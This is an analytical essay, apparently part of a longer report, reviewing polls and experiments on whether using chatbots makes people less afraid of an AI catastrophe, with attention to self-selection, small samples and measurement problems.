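Habituation should reduce worry about catastrophe, but not necessarily people's estimates of its probability. The best test is a question like the one Rethink Priorities asked about daily life, but limited to catastrophe, because a user could stop feeling uneasy about extinction while still worrying about their job.

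If using chatbots makes AI catastrophe seem less credible, users should judge it less likely. To test this, researchers need to ask how likely catastrophe is by a fixed date, preferably with a numerical answer. The same question can test the rival view that using capable AI makes the danger easier to believe, in which case users should give higher numbers.

Neither version makes a firm prediction about priority. A third version might predict that people will go on believing in the danger but get so used to it that they stop demanding action. A ranking of issues would be a poor test of this, since it also depends on other news. Pollsters could test it better by asking people how much effort governments should put into preventing an AI catastrophe and, separately, whether they still think one is likely.

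The usual question about concern doesn't suit any of these versions very well. Someone who gave extinction a 5% chance in 2023 and lay awake over it might now give it a 15% chance and sleep soundly. That person could truthfully report being either more or less concerned than before.

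## Do people who use chatbots fear AI less?

Several American polls have found that regular chatbot users think much better of AI than other people do. But these polls mostly measure whether people expect AI to be good or bad for society. There is much less evidence about fear of catastrophe, and some of it suggests that regular users are more afraid.

### Regular users and everyone else

In June 2025 YouGov asked 1,112 US adults what effect AI would have on society. Among people who used AI tools at least once a week, 51% expected a positive effect and 27% a negative one. Among all adults, the figures were 26% and 47%.

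This comparison understates the gap because "all adults" includes the weekly users. Weekly users made up 32% of the sample, so they accounted for about 9 of the 47 percentage points (0.32 × 27). The remaining 38 points came from the other 68% of adults, so about 56% of that group must have expected a negative effect (38/0.68). By the same arithmetic, about 14% of that group expected a positive effect. People who used AI less than weekly, or not at all, were therefore about twice as likely as weekly users to expect a negative effect.

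Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) gives a finer breakdown. The polling company conducted 10,890 interviews between April and August 2025, asking people how often they used AI outside work and whether they thought AI was a good or a bad thing.

| AI use outside work | Share of adults | AI is good | AI is bad | AI is very bad (included in "bad") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 6% | 72% | 12% | 3% |
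| A few days a week | 13% | 57% | 22% | 4% |
| A few times a month | 16% | 49% | 31% | 9% |
| A few times a year | 14% | 30% | 47% | 15% |
| Never | 51% | 22% | 55% | 26% |

Opinion of AI improves at every step from "never" to "every day", but as Civiqs points out, polling can't show whether using AI makes people like it or liking it makes people use it. The daily users may also be unusually keen on AI. They were only 6% of adults, while Pew found 24% using chatbots daily six months later, in a question that didn't exclude use at work.

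People who have used AI but don't use it regularly are much closer in their views to people who have never used it than to regular users. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 26% of regular users expected AI to affect society negatively, compared with 51% of those who had used it but not regularly and about 60% of those who had never used it. The middle group made up 43% of adults. Perhaps people grow calmer only with regular use, or perhaps those who disliked AI at first didn't go back to it.

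The same poll offers little evidence that just being around AI makes people view it more favorably. Among non-users, 62% of those who had seen someone else use AI expected a negative effect, compared with 60% of those who had not.

### The age groups that use AI most

Olson makes the opposite claim in *The people who use AI the most are also the most worried*, arguing that the latest figures, from Pew's February 2026 survey, contradict the comforting idea that people stop fearing a technology once they use it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report the figures in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*. Among adults under 30, 66% used chatbots and 48% expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, both the highest shares of any age group. Among people aged 65 and over, 23% used chatbots and 35% expected harm.

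These comparisons are between age groups, so they don't show whether the young people who use chatbots are the same ones who are worried. The invented figures below, for 100 younger and 100 older adults, roughly match Pew's totals.

| | Users | Worried users | Non-users | Worried non-users | All worried people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 younger adults | 70 | 28 (40%) | 30 | 21 (70%) | 49 |
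| 100 older adults | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 32 (40%) | 36 |
| All 200 | 90 | 32 (36%) | 110 | 53 (48%) | 85 |

Younger adults use chatbots more than older adults and worry more. Yet users worry less than non-users in both age groups and in the whole population. Something about being young, such as looking for a first job, could make people worry more whether or not they use chatbots. Statisticians call the mistake of assuming that individuals follow the same pattern as their groups the ecological fallacy.

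Pew could replace this table with a direct comparison of chatbot users and non-users, since it asked the same 5,119 people about their chatbot use and their opinions of AI. But the tables in Pew Research Center (2026) divide opinions by age, sex, ethnicity, income, party and how much people have heard about AI, not by whether they use chatbots. They do show how much Olson's headline depends on which groups are compared.

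| Group in Pew's survey | Use chatbots | Expect AI to harm society |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 66% | 48% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 35% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% |
| Asian adults | 70% | 24% |
| White adults | 46% | 43% |
| Men | 50% | 36% |
| Women | 47% | 43% |

Dividing the public by income or ethnicity would equally support the claim that the people who use AI most are the least worried. Adults under 30 and adults with high incomes use chatbots at the same rate, but their levels of worry differ by 15 points. Men and women use chatbots at almost the same rate but differ by seven points on worry, so use can't explain much of that gap.

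Even the age pattern is less clear than it looks. People under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots at all, but daily use is slightly higher among people aged 30 to 49 (34%, against 31% of under-30s). Older adults are also more often unsure what AI will do to society (21% of those 65 and over, against 8% of under-30s). If we leave out everyone who was unsure, the gap between the shares of the youngest and oldest groups who expected harm shrinks from 13 points to 8 (52% against 44%).

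Other polls have found that older people are more pessimistic about AI. In late 2024, YouGov found that 48% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to affect society negatively, compared with 31% of younger adults. In a poll that ended on June 1, 2026, 38% of adults aged 45 and over expected AI to affect their own lives negatively, compared with 32% of those under 45 (YouGov, 2026). Pew's youngest group, by contrast, was the most pessimistic on that question too. The two pollsters use different age bands and wordings. Pew also invites people at randomly chosen addresses, while YouGov draws on volunteers who have joined its online panel. Until someone works out which of these differences matters, it would be unwise to build a theory on the finding that young people are more worried.

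### Useful and dangerous at once

A person can find chatbots helpful and still expect AI to do great harm. In Pew's survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% thought chatbots hurt it. About half of adults use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users felt more productive. Yet 40% of all adults expected AI to be bad for society, and 16% expected it to be good.

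These totals don't show whether the same people hold both opinions, since the 30% and the 40% might not overlap at all. Elon University's 2026 survey is more helpful because users themselves reported both personal benefits and fear of harm to society.

Some of this split has little to do with AI, since YouGov notes that Americans tend to be more optimistic about their own lives than about other people's on many subjects. In its poll of May and June 2026, people were almost evenly divided on how AI would affect their own lives (37% positive, 35% negative) but much more pessimistic about its effect on the economy (17% positive, 41% negative). Someone who has a good experience with a chatbot might therefore become more optimistic about what AI will do to their own life without changing their view of what it will do to the economy.

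A study of Serbian adults suggests that people judge usefulness and danger almost separately. Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, measured four attitudes to ChatGPT among 472 people, including the belief that it is a danger to humanity. They then tested how well positive and negative attitudes to AI in general predicted each one. The coefficients run roughly from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship after accounting for the other factors in the model.

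Positive attitudes to AI strongly predicted seeing ChatGPT as a personal assistant, with coefficients of 0.70 among men and 0.58 among women. They did not predict a weaker belief that ChatGPT endangers humanity. The coefficient for that belief was 0.03 among men, which could easily be chance, and 0.12 among women, so women who were more positive about AI saw slightly more danger. Negative attitudes predicted the belief well, with coefficients of 0.52 among men and 0.50 among women.

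If this holds more widely, giving people more reasons to like AI wouldn't necessarily make it seem less dangerous. That would be a problem for both the affect heuristic and premise 3. But the participants were mostly young women recruited by students or through social networks, and the researchers adjusted their model because the first version fitted the data badly. They also didn't include how often people used ChatGPT, so we can't learn from the study whether heavy users see less danger.

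### Comparisons that come near catastrophe

Few polls seem to directly compare fear of extinction among chatbot users and non-users. In the June 2025 poll, 43% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, but YouGov's article compares weekly users with other people only on their views of AI's general effect on society. A year later, 22% agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds artificial superintelligence, while 50% disagreed. YouGov's article on that poll doesn't separate users from non-users either.

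Some evidence comes from a survey of 1,099 US adults that the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, ran between May and July 2023. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used the survey to study support for regulation. They measured perceived risk by averaging people's agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that AI or robots may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. They measured exposure by averaging how often people said they encountered AI systems and how often they said they encountered news or stories about AI, both on a scale from "never" to "daily".

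People with more exposure saw slightly less risk (correlation −0.11). If the relationship is linear, someone who answered "daily" to both exposure questions would score about 0.6 points lower on the seven-point risk scale than someone who answered "never" to both. Exposure accounts for about 1% of the variation in perceived risk between people (0.11²).

Exposure to AI had a correlation of 0.49 with trust in AI technologies, such as chatbots and robots, and so accounts for about 24% of the variation in trust. People with more exposure trusted these technologies much more, but were only slightly less likely to think AI dangerous. We would expect roughly this pattern if the comfort people get from using AI is mostly limited to the products they know.

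More exposed people were also less likely to support slowing AI down (−0.21) or banning its most advanced forms (−0.12). Only the link with support for slowing AI down remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, income and other characteristics.

But neither measure quite fits the question. Someone who uses chatbots daily but never follows the news could have the same exposure score as someone who reads about AI every morning but never uses a chatbot. These two kinds of exposure might push fear in opposite directions. Only one of the four risk statements was about extinction, so the small correlation might come entirely from the milder harms. The survey also took place in the months after the extinction warnings first made headlines, when few people had used chatbots for long.

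*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) measures use better but asks a narrower question about danger. It asked members of the public and AI researchers about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that can feel things. Members of the public who used generative AI more often were less likely to think such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without feelings. Among AI researchers, frequent use had no significant relationship with this belief.

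That is some evidence that users are calmer about danger to humanity. But the question doesn't distinguish people who think AI would be equally safe with or without feelings from people who think it would be equally deadly, since both could say that feelings make no difference to the danger.

### Knowing a great deal about AI

People who say they know a lot about AI seem to be more afraid of extinction than other people. In YouGov's late 2024 poll, 36% of adults were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. Among the 12% who said they knew a great deal about AI, 49% were concerned, which implies about 34% among everyone else.

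The knowledgeable group contained only about 130 people. Given its size and YouGov's weighting, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is probably real but might be quite small. People also rated their own knowledge. Some may work with AI, some may have followed the debate about extinction closely, and some may tend to say they know a great deal about most things.

Knowing about AI is also different from using it. Someone can read books about the dangers of superintelligence without opening a chatbot, so knowledge and use could plausibly have opposite effects on fear.

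Better-informed people are not always more frightened, though. The academic experts in the German study described earlier thought it much less likely than the public did that AI would escape human control or destroy humanity. The experts' knowledge came from their profession, while YouGov's respondents rated their own knowledge, and the studies took place in different countries. Different kinds of knowledge about AI may relate to fear in different ways.

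Hearing about AI seems to affect whether people have an opinion more than whether they worry. In Pew's 2026 survey, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than those who had heard a little to think it would be good for society (20% against 13%). But they were about equally likely to think it would be bad (39% against 41%), and half as likely to be unsure (8% against 16%). Among the 127 people who had heard nothing at all, only 25% thought it would be bad and 50% didn't know. That is a small sample, but the pattern is plausible, because it's hard to worry about something you've never heard of.

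### Who becomes a user

Self-selection could produce the whole gap between users and non-users. Suppose that 50 people are worried about AI and 50 are relaxed. If 70% of the relaxed people and 30% of the worried ones take up a chatbot, 15 of the 50 users (30%) will be worried, compared with 35 of the 50 non-users (70%), although nobody has changed their mind. This 40-point gap is about as large as the one Civiqs found between daily users and people who never use AI.

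Many non-users hold a low opinion of chatbots. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% of them cited concern about their personal information as a major reason for not using chatbots, and 45% cited distrust of the chatbots' accuracy. Two thirds thought they were unlikely to use one in the next 12 months, and only 5% thought it very or extremely likely. Some may have formed their opinion by trying a chatbot and giving up, in which case use made them more negative.

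Researchers have drawn the wrong conclusion from this kind of gap before. In the 2000s, few Americans knew much about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Pollsters found that those who did were much more likely than others to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Researchers inferred that the public would view the technology more favorably as it became familiar.

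In 2009 the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested whether learning about a technology makes people like it more, by giving some people balanced information about nanotechnology's risks and benefits. On the whole, the information did not make them more favourable, and they divided according to their values. People who favoured individual enterprise and traditional authority tended to see more benefit, while people who favoured equality and collective responsibility tended to see more risk. The first group had also been more likely to know about nanotechnology already. People familiar with nanotechnology had tended to view it favourably largely because those inclined to like it had sought it out.

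The same could be true of chatbots, but the parallel isn't exact, because reading a page about nanotechnology is very different from using a chatbot every day for a year to help with tasks such as tax returns.

Researchers can reduce the problem of self-selection by studying AI that people didn't choose. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* (Khan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) analysed an April and May 2024 survey of 8,065 employees in 27 European Union countries. It measured how often digital technologies, including AI, performed management tasks such as hiring, scheduling and monitoring at each person's workplace. Most employees have little say in whether their employer uses such systems. Respondents also said whether they thought that AI and robots steal jobs, destroy more jobs than they create and harm communication between colleagues.

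More exposed workers found AI slightly less threatening. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a drop of 0.037 standard deviations in how threatened they felt. Exposure, digital skills and employer training together explained 0.2% of the variation in how threatened people felt. The relationship with exposure was no longer statistically significant when the researchers accounted for similarities among workers in the same country.

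People who choose to use AI tend to be calmer about it, but that pattern is almost entirely absent here. This fits self-selection, but it also fits premise 1, that familiarity should reassure people less when they had no choice. Software that monitors workers might also give them new reasons to feel threatened, which could cancel out any reassurance from getting used to it. The study was also about threats to jobs and working relationships, not chatbots or catastrophe.

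Self-selection can also make the figures for users misleading as chatbots spread, because average worry can rise among both users and non-users without anyone becoming more worried. If three users rate their worry at 1, 2 and 3 out of 10, and three non-users rate theirs at 5, 8 and 9, the averages are 2 for users and about 7.3 for non-users. If the person at 5 then starts using a chatbot and stays just as worried, the users' average rises to 2.75 and the non-users' average rises to 8.5.

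Even without a panel survey or an experiment, pollsters could test for self-selection more thoroughly by adding a few questions about unrelated hazards. If chatbot users are also calmer than other people about nuclear power, pesticides and flying, much of their calm about AI probably didn't come from chatbots.

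## Does using a chatbot change what people believe about AI?

To avoid self-selection, three teams randomly assigned who would use a chatbot in studies run between April and July 2023, when people who had hardly used one were still easy to find. All three asked participants about AI in general, so their results are relevant to carry-over, the spread of reduced fear from the chatbot to other kinds of AI.

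### A first conversation

*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 220 people in April 2023. Some had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, and the others had none. The researchers preregistered the experiment, meaning they put their plan on record before collecting the data.

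People who had talked to the chatbot were less afraid of it and enjoyed it more, but were also more critical and realistic about its abilities. The researchers then looked at AI in other fields, including medicine, recruitment and governance. Fear was lower for familiar, concrete uses such as medical AI, but not for more abstract or speculative ones. People's hopes for what AI might do for society did not change. Governance is the closest of these fields to a catastrophe scenario because it gives AI power over people's lives, but a program that helps a council allocate housing is still very different from one that nobody can switch off.

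A survey conducted before and after ChatGPT's release fits the result for medicine. *ChatGPT use reduces uncertainty on healthcare AI*, an article on HealthManagement.org, reports that people who had been undecided about AI in healthcare were more likely to come to see benefits if they had tried ChatGPT. Overall, views grew more cautious over the same period. People chose for themselves whether to use ChatGPT, so those who tried it may already have been leaning in its favour.

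Carry-over to concrete uses but not to speculative fears is what we would expect if people unlearn only the fears that experience can test. However, an experiment with 220 people can easily miss a real effect. Suppose 110 people in each group answer a yes-or-no question on which opinion is about evenly split. The margin of error for the difference between the groups is then about 13 points, so the experiment would usually miss a true fall of ten points. Ratings on a scale are somewhat more sensitive than yes-or-no answers, but there could still be an effect on speculative fears that is too small for this experiment to detect.

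### Three tasks with ChatGPT

A larger experiment three months later did find an effect on a question closely related to AI catastrophe. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) studied 1,041 working-age UK adults with ChatGPT accounts. They randomly chose 504 to use ChatGPT for three tasks and told the other 537 to do them without it. Participants improved a rude, badly spelt email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing articles on universal basic income were, and answered questions about a difficult text adapted from a law school admission test. The whole survey typically took 28 minutes, and the best tenth of each group earned a bonus.

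Participants then said whether they agreed with four statements about AI and how likely they thought they were to lose their jobs over the next five years for each of two reasons.

| Statement | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Difference in points, with margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% | −10.2 (±6.1) |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% | −8.3 (±5.9) |
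| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% | +8.8 (±5.7) |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% | +7.5 (±6.1) |
| AI, software or a robot will probably replace me at work | 19.1% | 16.4% | −2.7 (±4.7) |
| I will probably lose my job through lacking technological skills | 9.2% | 9.4% | +0.2 (±3.5) |

The largest difference was in views of AI as a threat to humanity. If ChatGPT had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 1,000 experiments, so the result would survive a strict correction for the ten outcomes tested. The researchers had also preregistered the opposite prediction, that using ChatGPT would make people more negative about AI, so they are less likely to have produced this result by accident.

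This is the best evidence for the causal part of premise 3. The effect happens to be about the size assumed in the earlier example of how growing use might lower public fear.

But "a serious threat to humanity" is vague. Someone who took it to mean mass unemployment or widespread false information could stop agreeing with the statement without thinking extinction any less likely. The researchers also asked their questions right after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the difference lasted.

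Another problem is that the comparison group was told not to use ChatGPT, which may have made AI seem more suspect. Its members also spent part of their evening working through a law school text, while the other group could use ChatGPT for it. People who have just had an easier time may answer all kinds of questions more cheerfully. In a trial run, the researchers included a group that heard nothing about AI beforehand, but they dropped it because its answers were worse and many of its members used ChatGPT anyway. Without such a group, it is hard to say how much of the ten-point gap came from ChatGPT reassuring people and how much from the ban unsettling them.

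The participants were also unusual. In the spring of 2023, only about 16% of the people YouGov asked had a ChatGPT account (5,350 of 34,211). Two-thirds of the final sample were men and nearly 80% had degrees. Agreement that AI threatens humanity was 12.4 points lower with ChatGPT among graduates and 6.8 points lower among everyone else. That difference could easily be chance, but if it is real, the effect on the general public would be smaller than in this sample. Only 30% of the sample used ChatGPT weekly, and 23% never used it. Leaving out the frequent users gave much the same results.

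The 10.2-point figure comes from a working paper. The abstract of the version accepted by the *Journal of European Public Policy* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025) covers job risk and support for retraining but doesn't mention general attitudes to AI. The University of St.Gallen's summary of the published study, *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), still reports that people with access to ChatGPT felt more positive about AI.

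### Reassured by a useful tool or a limited one?

The two experiments' results may be compatible. An experiment the size of Schmidt's would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Haslberger and colleagues found. The tasks also differed. Participants in one experiment had a conversation with a chatbot, while those in the other used ChatGPT to do paid work, and a large majority of them rated it as useful. Under the affect heuristic, people who like a tool should also see it as less dangerous. That would explain why all four general attitudes toward AI became more favourable in the British experiment. Fear of losing one's job hardly changed, but few people had that fear to begin with, so it had less room to fall.

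Using ChatGPT may also have reassured people by showing them what it couldn't do. At the end of the British survey, participants wrote down what they thought mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on jobs. The researchers removed 38 answers that a chatbot had probably written. In the rest, people who had used ChatGPT wrote more about the limits of current AI and less about job losses than those who hadn't, while safety and ethics came up equally often in both groups. The differences were tiny, at about 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points of the text. But Schmidt and colleagues also found that contact made people more critical of the chatbot's abilities.

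If people became calmer in 2023 because they noticed the chatbot's limits, the same experiment might have a different result today. GPT-3.5 made frequent, obvious mistakes. Many users now think the models are smarter than them, and someone who reaches that conclusion during an experiment might become more worried. If familiarity or control calmed people instead, the result should depend less on how capable the model is. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning participants an old or a new model for the same tasks, then asking how likely they think AI is to escape human control.

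### Ten minutes and five evenings

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked more directly about an AI takeover. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes their experiment, in which 402 Americans answered an online survey in June 2023. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to use ChatGPT or one of two companion chatbots, Replika and Anima, for at least ten minutes immediately beforehand. The others went straight to the survey, which included the statements "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world". Most participants disagreed with both.

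The abstract of *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Guingrich and Graziano's paper, says that they studied the effect of the conversation, but the results it gives are about personality and social life. Neither the abstract nor Hedrih's article reports whether the conversation had an effect, although the experiment is sometimes cited as showing that a chat makes no difference to such fears. Even a clear null result would be fairly weak evidence. With about 200 people in each group, a ten-point effect on a yes-or-no question would have only slightly better than an even chance of reaching statistical significance. And when most people already reject the idea of an AI takeover, a conversation can't lead many more to reject it.

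People who were more agreeable, less neurotic and less lonely tended to view AI's large-scale impact more favorably, as did those who were more comfortable with technology. People presumably had these traits long before they used ChatGPT, which makes it more plausible that temperament explains part of the difference between users and non-users.

*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026) describes a two-week experiment at a university in Singapore. Each of the 52 participants talked to ChatGPT as they would to a friend for at least five minutes on five consecutive evenings, and kept a diary instead on five other evenings. The order of the two weeks was random.

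After the week with ChatGPT, participants rated the technology as more empathetic and more lifelike than after the week with the diary. Their general attitudes to AI did not differ between the two. They reported higher self-esteem after the diary week, but since nobody measured it at the start, it's unclear whether the diary raised it or the chatbot lowered it.

The lack of a baseline also makes a lasting change in attitude hard to detect. Of the 52 participants, 27 used ChatGPT in the first week and kept the diary in the second. If five evenings with ChatGPT permanently improved their opinion of AI, both of their surveys would include the improvement, and comparing the two would show no change. The effect would show up only in the other 25, who kept the diary first, so it would appear at about half its true size. The design is much better at detecting a reaction that disappears by the following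 week.

The researchers recruited 86 people. Thirteen missed a compulsory briefing, 15 didn't complete the tasks or surveys properly, and six withdrew. The remaining 52 followed the instructions for ten evenings, and may have been more interested in the subject than most people. The general attitude scale, with items such as "I want to use technologies that rely on AI", also wasn't designed to measure fear of catastrophe. So the experiment shows that someone can start to see a chatbot as warmer and more alive within a week without noticeably changing their view of AI as a whole.

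### Weeks, months and years

Studies of longer use lack some of the advantages of an experiment. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) followed staff at North Carolina's transport department while they tried out Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software. *From Novelty to Normalisation* (Gerard, Macleod and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at Ulster University in Northern Ireland each February for three years. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up with people who had taken part in a five-week chatbot experiment a year earlier.

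| Study | Who answered | Period | Were they the same people each time? | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoghli and colleagues | 124 employees | Eight weeks in 2025 | Yes | None |
| Gerard and colleagues | 599 to 780 students and staff a year | February 2024 to February 2026 | No, a new sample each year, though people could take part again | None |
| Suh and colleagues | 114 US adults | June 2024 to August 2025 | Yes | For the first five weeks only |

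Employees in North Carolina rated Copilot as less useful after eight weeks than they had expected. Their trust in it, intention to use it and opinion of how easy it was to use hardly changed. Individual views shifted more than these averages show. Of those the researchers had classed as sceptics, 40% became more positive, while 68% of the "champions" became less enthusiastic.

Some of that movement would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind, because of regression to the mean. People who give very high or very low ratings in one survey include some who were in an unusually good or bad mood that day, and their next ratings will tend to be closer to the average. Surveying a comparison group of employees who were still waiting for Copilot would have shown how much of this movement to expect.

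After the trial, fewer employees mentioned worries about accuracy and privacy, and more mentioned jobs and skills. Users can check accuracy every day, so the drop in that worry fits the idea that experience reduces fears that people can test for themselves. But staff also had compulsory training on privacy and the correct use of AI, which could have had the same effect. The greater concern about jobs is closer to the rival prediction, that capable AI makes some dangers more vivid. Half an hour with ChatGPT had produced no such increase in Britain in 2023, but these employees had much longer to think about it and used a later system in their own work.

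People at Ulster reported more experience with chatbots every year. Between 2024 and 2026, agreement that they had used ChatGPT or similar tools rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale among students and by 0.75 among teaching staff. But between 2025 and 2026, students' agreement that AI has value in education fell by 0.28 points, and their agreement that students should be restricted from using it for coursework rose by 0.26.

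The researchers drew a new sample each year, so these changes don't necessarily mean that any student changed their mind. Many of the final-year students who answered in 2024 had left by 2026, and the first-years who answered in 2026 were still at school in 2024. Newcomers who grew up with chatbots may have arrived with different opinions. The survey covered coursework, marking and university policy rather than danger to humanity.

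Neither study shows the growth in liking that the mere exposure effect predicts. Liking may grow during the first few encounters, with disappointment setting in later. But both studies lack a comparison group, so they can't separate the effects of use from those of news coverage, new products or changing rules at work and university.

### Fading in both directions

Suh's study of 114 Americans offers the closest look at how the same people's feelings changed over a long period. In the summer of 2024, the original researchers asked some participants to use a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, for purposes such as talking through personal struggles or managing stress. The rest used AI as they normally would. Everyone answered the same questions about AI before and after the five weeks and again a year later.

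| Measure | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on AI (5 to 20) | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 |
| Positive attitudes (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| Negative attitudes (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |

Over the 14 months, people came to depend on AI slightly more, but their positive and negative attitudes both weakened, which Suh and colleagues describe as feelings dissipating over time. If experience had persuaded people that AI was good and harmless, their positive attitudes should have risen or held steady as their negative ones fell. Both would fade if people were getting used to AI, so the results seem to fit habituation better.

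The timing fits habituation less well. If people were getting used to AI, their fear should have fallen fastest in the early weeks. But negative attitudes rose slightly during the five weeks when about 60% of these participants were using a chatbot every day on the researchers' instructions, and the whole decline came in the following year. Many participants had used AI before the study, though, so they may have passed that early period before it began.

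The two groups were also similar at the end. On the negative scale, those assigned to daily use averaged 3.21 in August 2025 and the others averaged 3.11, a difference well within the range of chance. If chatbot use makes feelings fade, five extra weeks of it evidently had no detectable effect a year later. This isn't strong evidence against the idea, because the comparison group was free to use AI throughout and both groups were free to use it for the next 12 months.

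Averages can also show a pattern that no individual shows. Suppose half the participants decided AI was less dangerous than they had thought, and the other half decided it was less useful. Negative attitudes and enthusiasm would both fall on average, although everyone had changed their opinion for a reason and nobody had habituated. The researchers could check this by testing whether the people whose negative attitudes weakened most also lost the most enthusiasm.

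Bored respondents might produce similar figures. Both attitude scores moved towards 3, the neutral answer, as they would if people answering the same questions for a third time ticked the middle box more often. This would also raise the dependence score, which started near the bottom of its scale. The researchers expected the final survey to take 45 minutes, and half the participants finished in 19 or less. But people's motivation to use AI fell between the second and third surveys, away from the middle of its scale, which careless answering wouldn't explain.

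More basically, it is unclear whether a lower negative score means a milder or a harsher view of AI. Researchers often reverse the negative items on this scale, so that a higher number means a milder view. Suh and colleagues write that negative attitudes declined, but they don't say whether they had reversed the items. If they had, participants became both less positive and more negative about AI over the year. That would be disenchantment rather than a fading of both attitudes, and it would be evidence against both habituation and the claim that use calms people.

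Of the 149 people who completed the original experiment, 35 did not answer the final survey. They tended to be younger and more impulsive than those who did, and 74% of them had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of the others. If the scores are taken at face value, negative attitudes fell by an average of 0.28 points among the 114 who answered. If the missing 35 had become half a point more negative, the average fall across all 149 would have been only about 0.10. There is no particular reason to think they did, but people who had come to hate AI might well skip a 45-minute survey about it.

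The panel also excludes people who first tried AI in 2025, because everyone in it had been willing to join a chatbot study in June 2024. Newer users may be more reluctant or more sceptical. The study also had no comparison group that went without AI for the year. The products, the news and the participants' lives all changed during that time, and 25 people who had not reported a mental health condition at the start reported one at the end. The study can therefore show that feelings changed in a small group of people who used AI, but not that using AI caused the change.

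### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned people to months of chatbot use and then measured their belief in an AI catastrophe. Haslberger's experiment is the closest to this question, but it lasted about half an hour. The American experiment came closest to the needed duration, with five weeks of assigned use and a follow-up after a year. But its broad attitude scale combined many complaints about AI, so even a clear result would not have shown what people thought about catastrophe.

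An experiment that did both would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference on a yes-or-no question, researchers would need about 390 people in each group. Detecting a five-point difference would take nearly 1,600 per group, and if people dropped out at the same rate as in Suh's study, researchers would have to recruit about 2,050 per group to end up with that many. Asking for a numerical probability instead might reduce these numbers somewhat and would make the answers easier to interpret.

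Keeping the comparison group away from AI for several months would be difficult. Researchers could instead randomly choose some regular users to give up chatbots for a month, then test whether their fear returns, as habituation predicts. Choosing at random would rule out a bad experience as the reason they quit. However, the people most attached to their chatbots would probably refuse to take part, and months of use might have affected them most.

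Employers could run a longer trial without asking anyone to give anything up. A company that can't train all its staff at once could randomly choose which departments get an AI assistant in January and which wait until July. Both groups would answer the same questions about AI catastrophe in December and again in June. Some staff in the second group would no doubt use ChatGPT at home while they waited, which would make any effect look smaller than it was.

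## Did public fear fall as chatbot use spread?

On some measures, Americans became less worried about AI between 2023 and early 2025, while chatbot use grew. They then became more worried while use kept growing, and by 2026 these measures were back near their 2023 levels. Premise 4 predicts the fall in worry but not the later rise.

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that most surveys of opinion on AI are snapshots, and that long series of comparable answers are rare. Three American series are useful here. YouGov has asked about human extinction since April 2023; MarketingProfs gives the details of its late-2024 poll, and YouGov (2026) has the newest national figure. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports Gallup's survey with Bentley University. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report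 Pew's longest series on how people feel about AI.

| Series | Question | Answer counted | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, extinction | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | Very or somewhat concerned | April 2023: 46%; November–December 2024: 36%; March 2025: 37%; June 2025: 43%; March–April 2026: 45% |
| YouGov, society | Will the effects of AI on society be positive or negative? | Very or somewhat negative | December 2024: 34%; March 2025: 40%; April 2025: 41%; June 2025: 47%; March–April 2026: 46% |
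| Bentley-Gallup | Does AI do more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both? | More harm than good | 2023: 40%; 2025: 31%; May 2026: 39% |
| Pew | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both? | More concerned than excited | 2021: 37%; 2022: 38%; 2023: 52%; 2024: 51%; 2025: 50%; June 2026: 52% |

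The questions in the table are shortened. Only the first is about catastrophe. That row leaves out YouGov's early 2026 question about "a technology".

### The dip

Chance can't explain the whole dip. YouGov found a ten-point fall between its first poll of April 2023, which had a margin of error of about one point, and its late-2024 poll, which had a margin of about four. Gallup found a nine-point fall between 2023 and 2025. If its samples in those years were similar in size to its 2026 sample of 3,270 people, chance would almost never produce a change that large.

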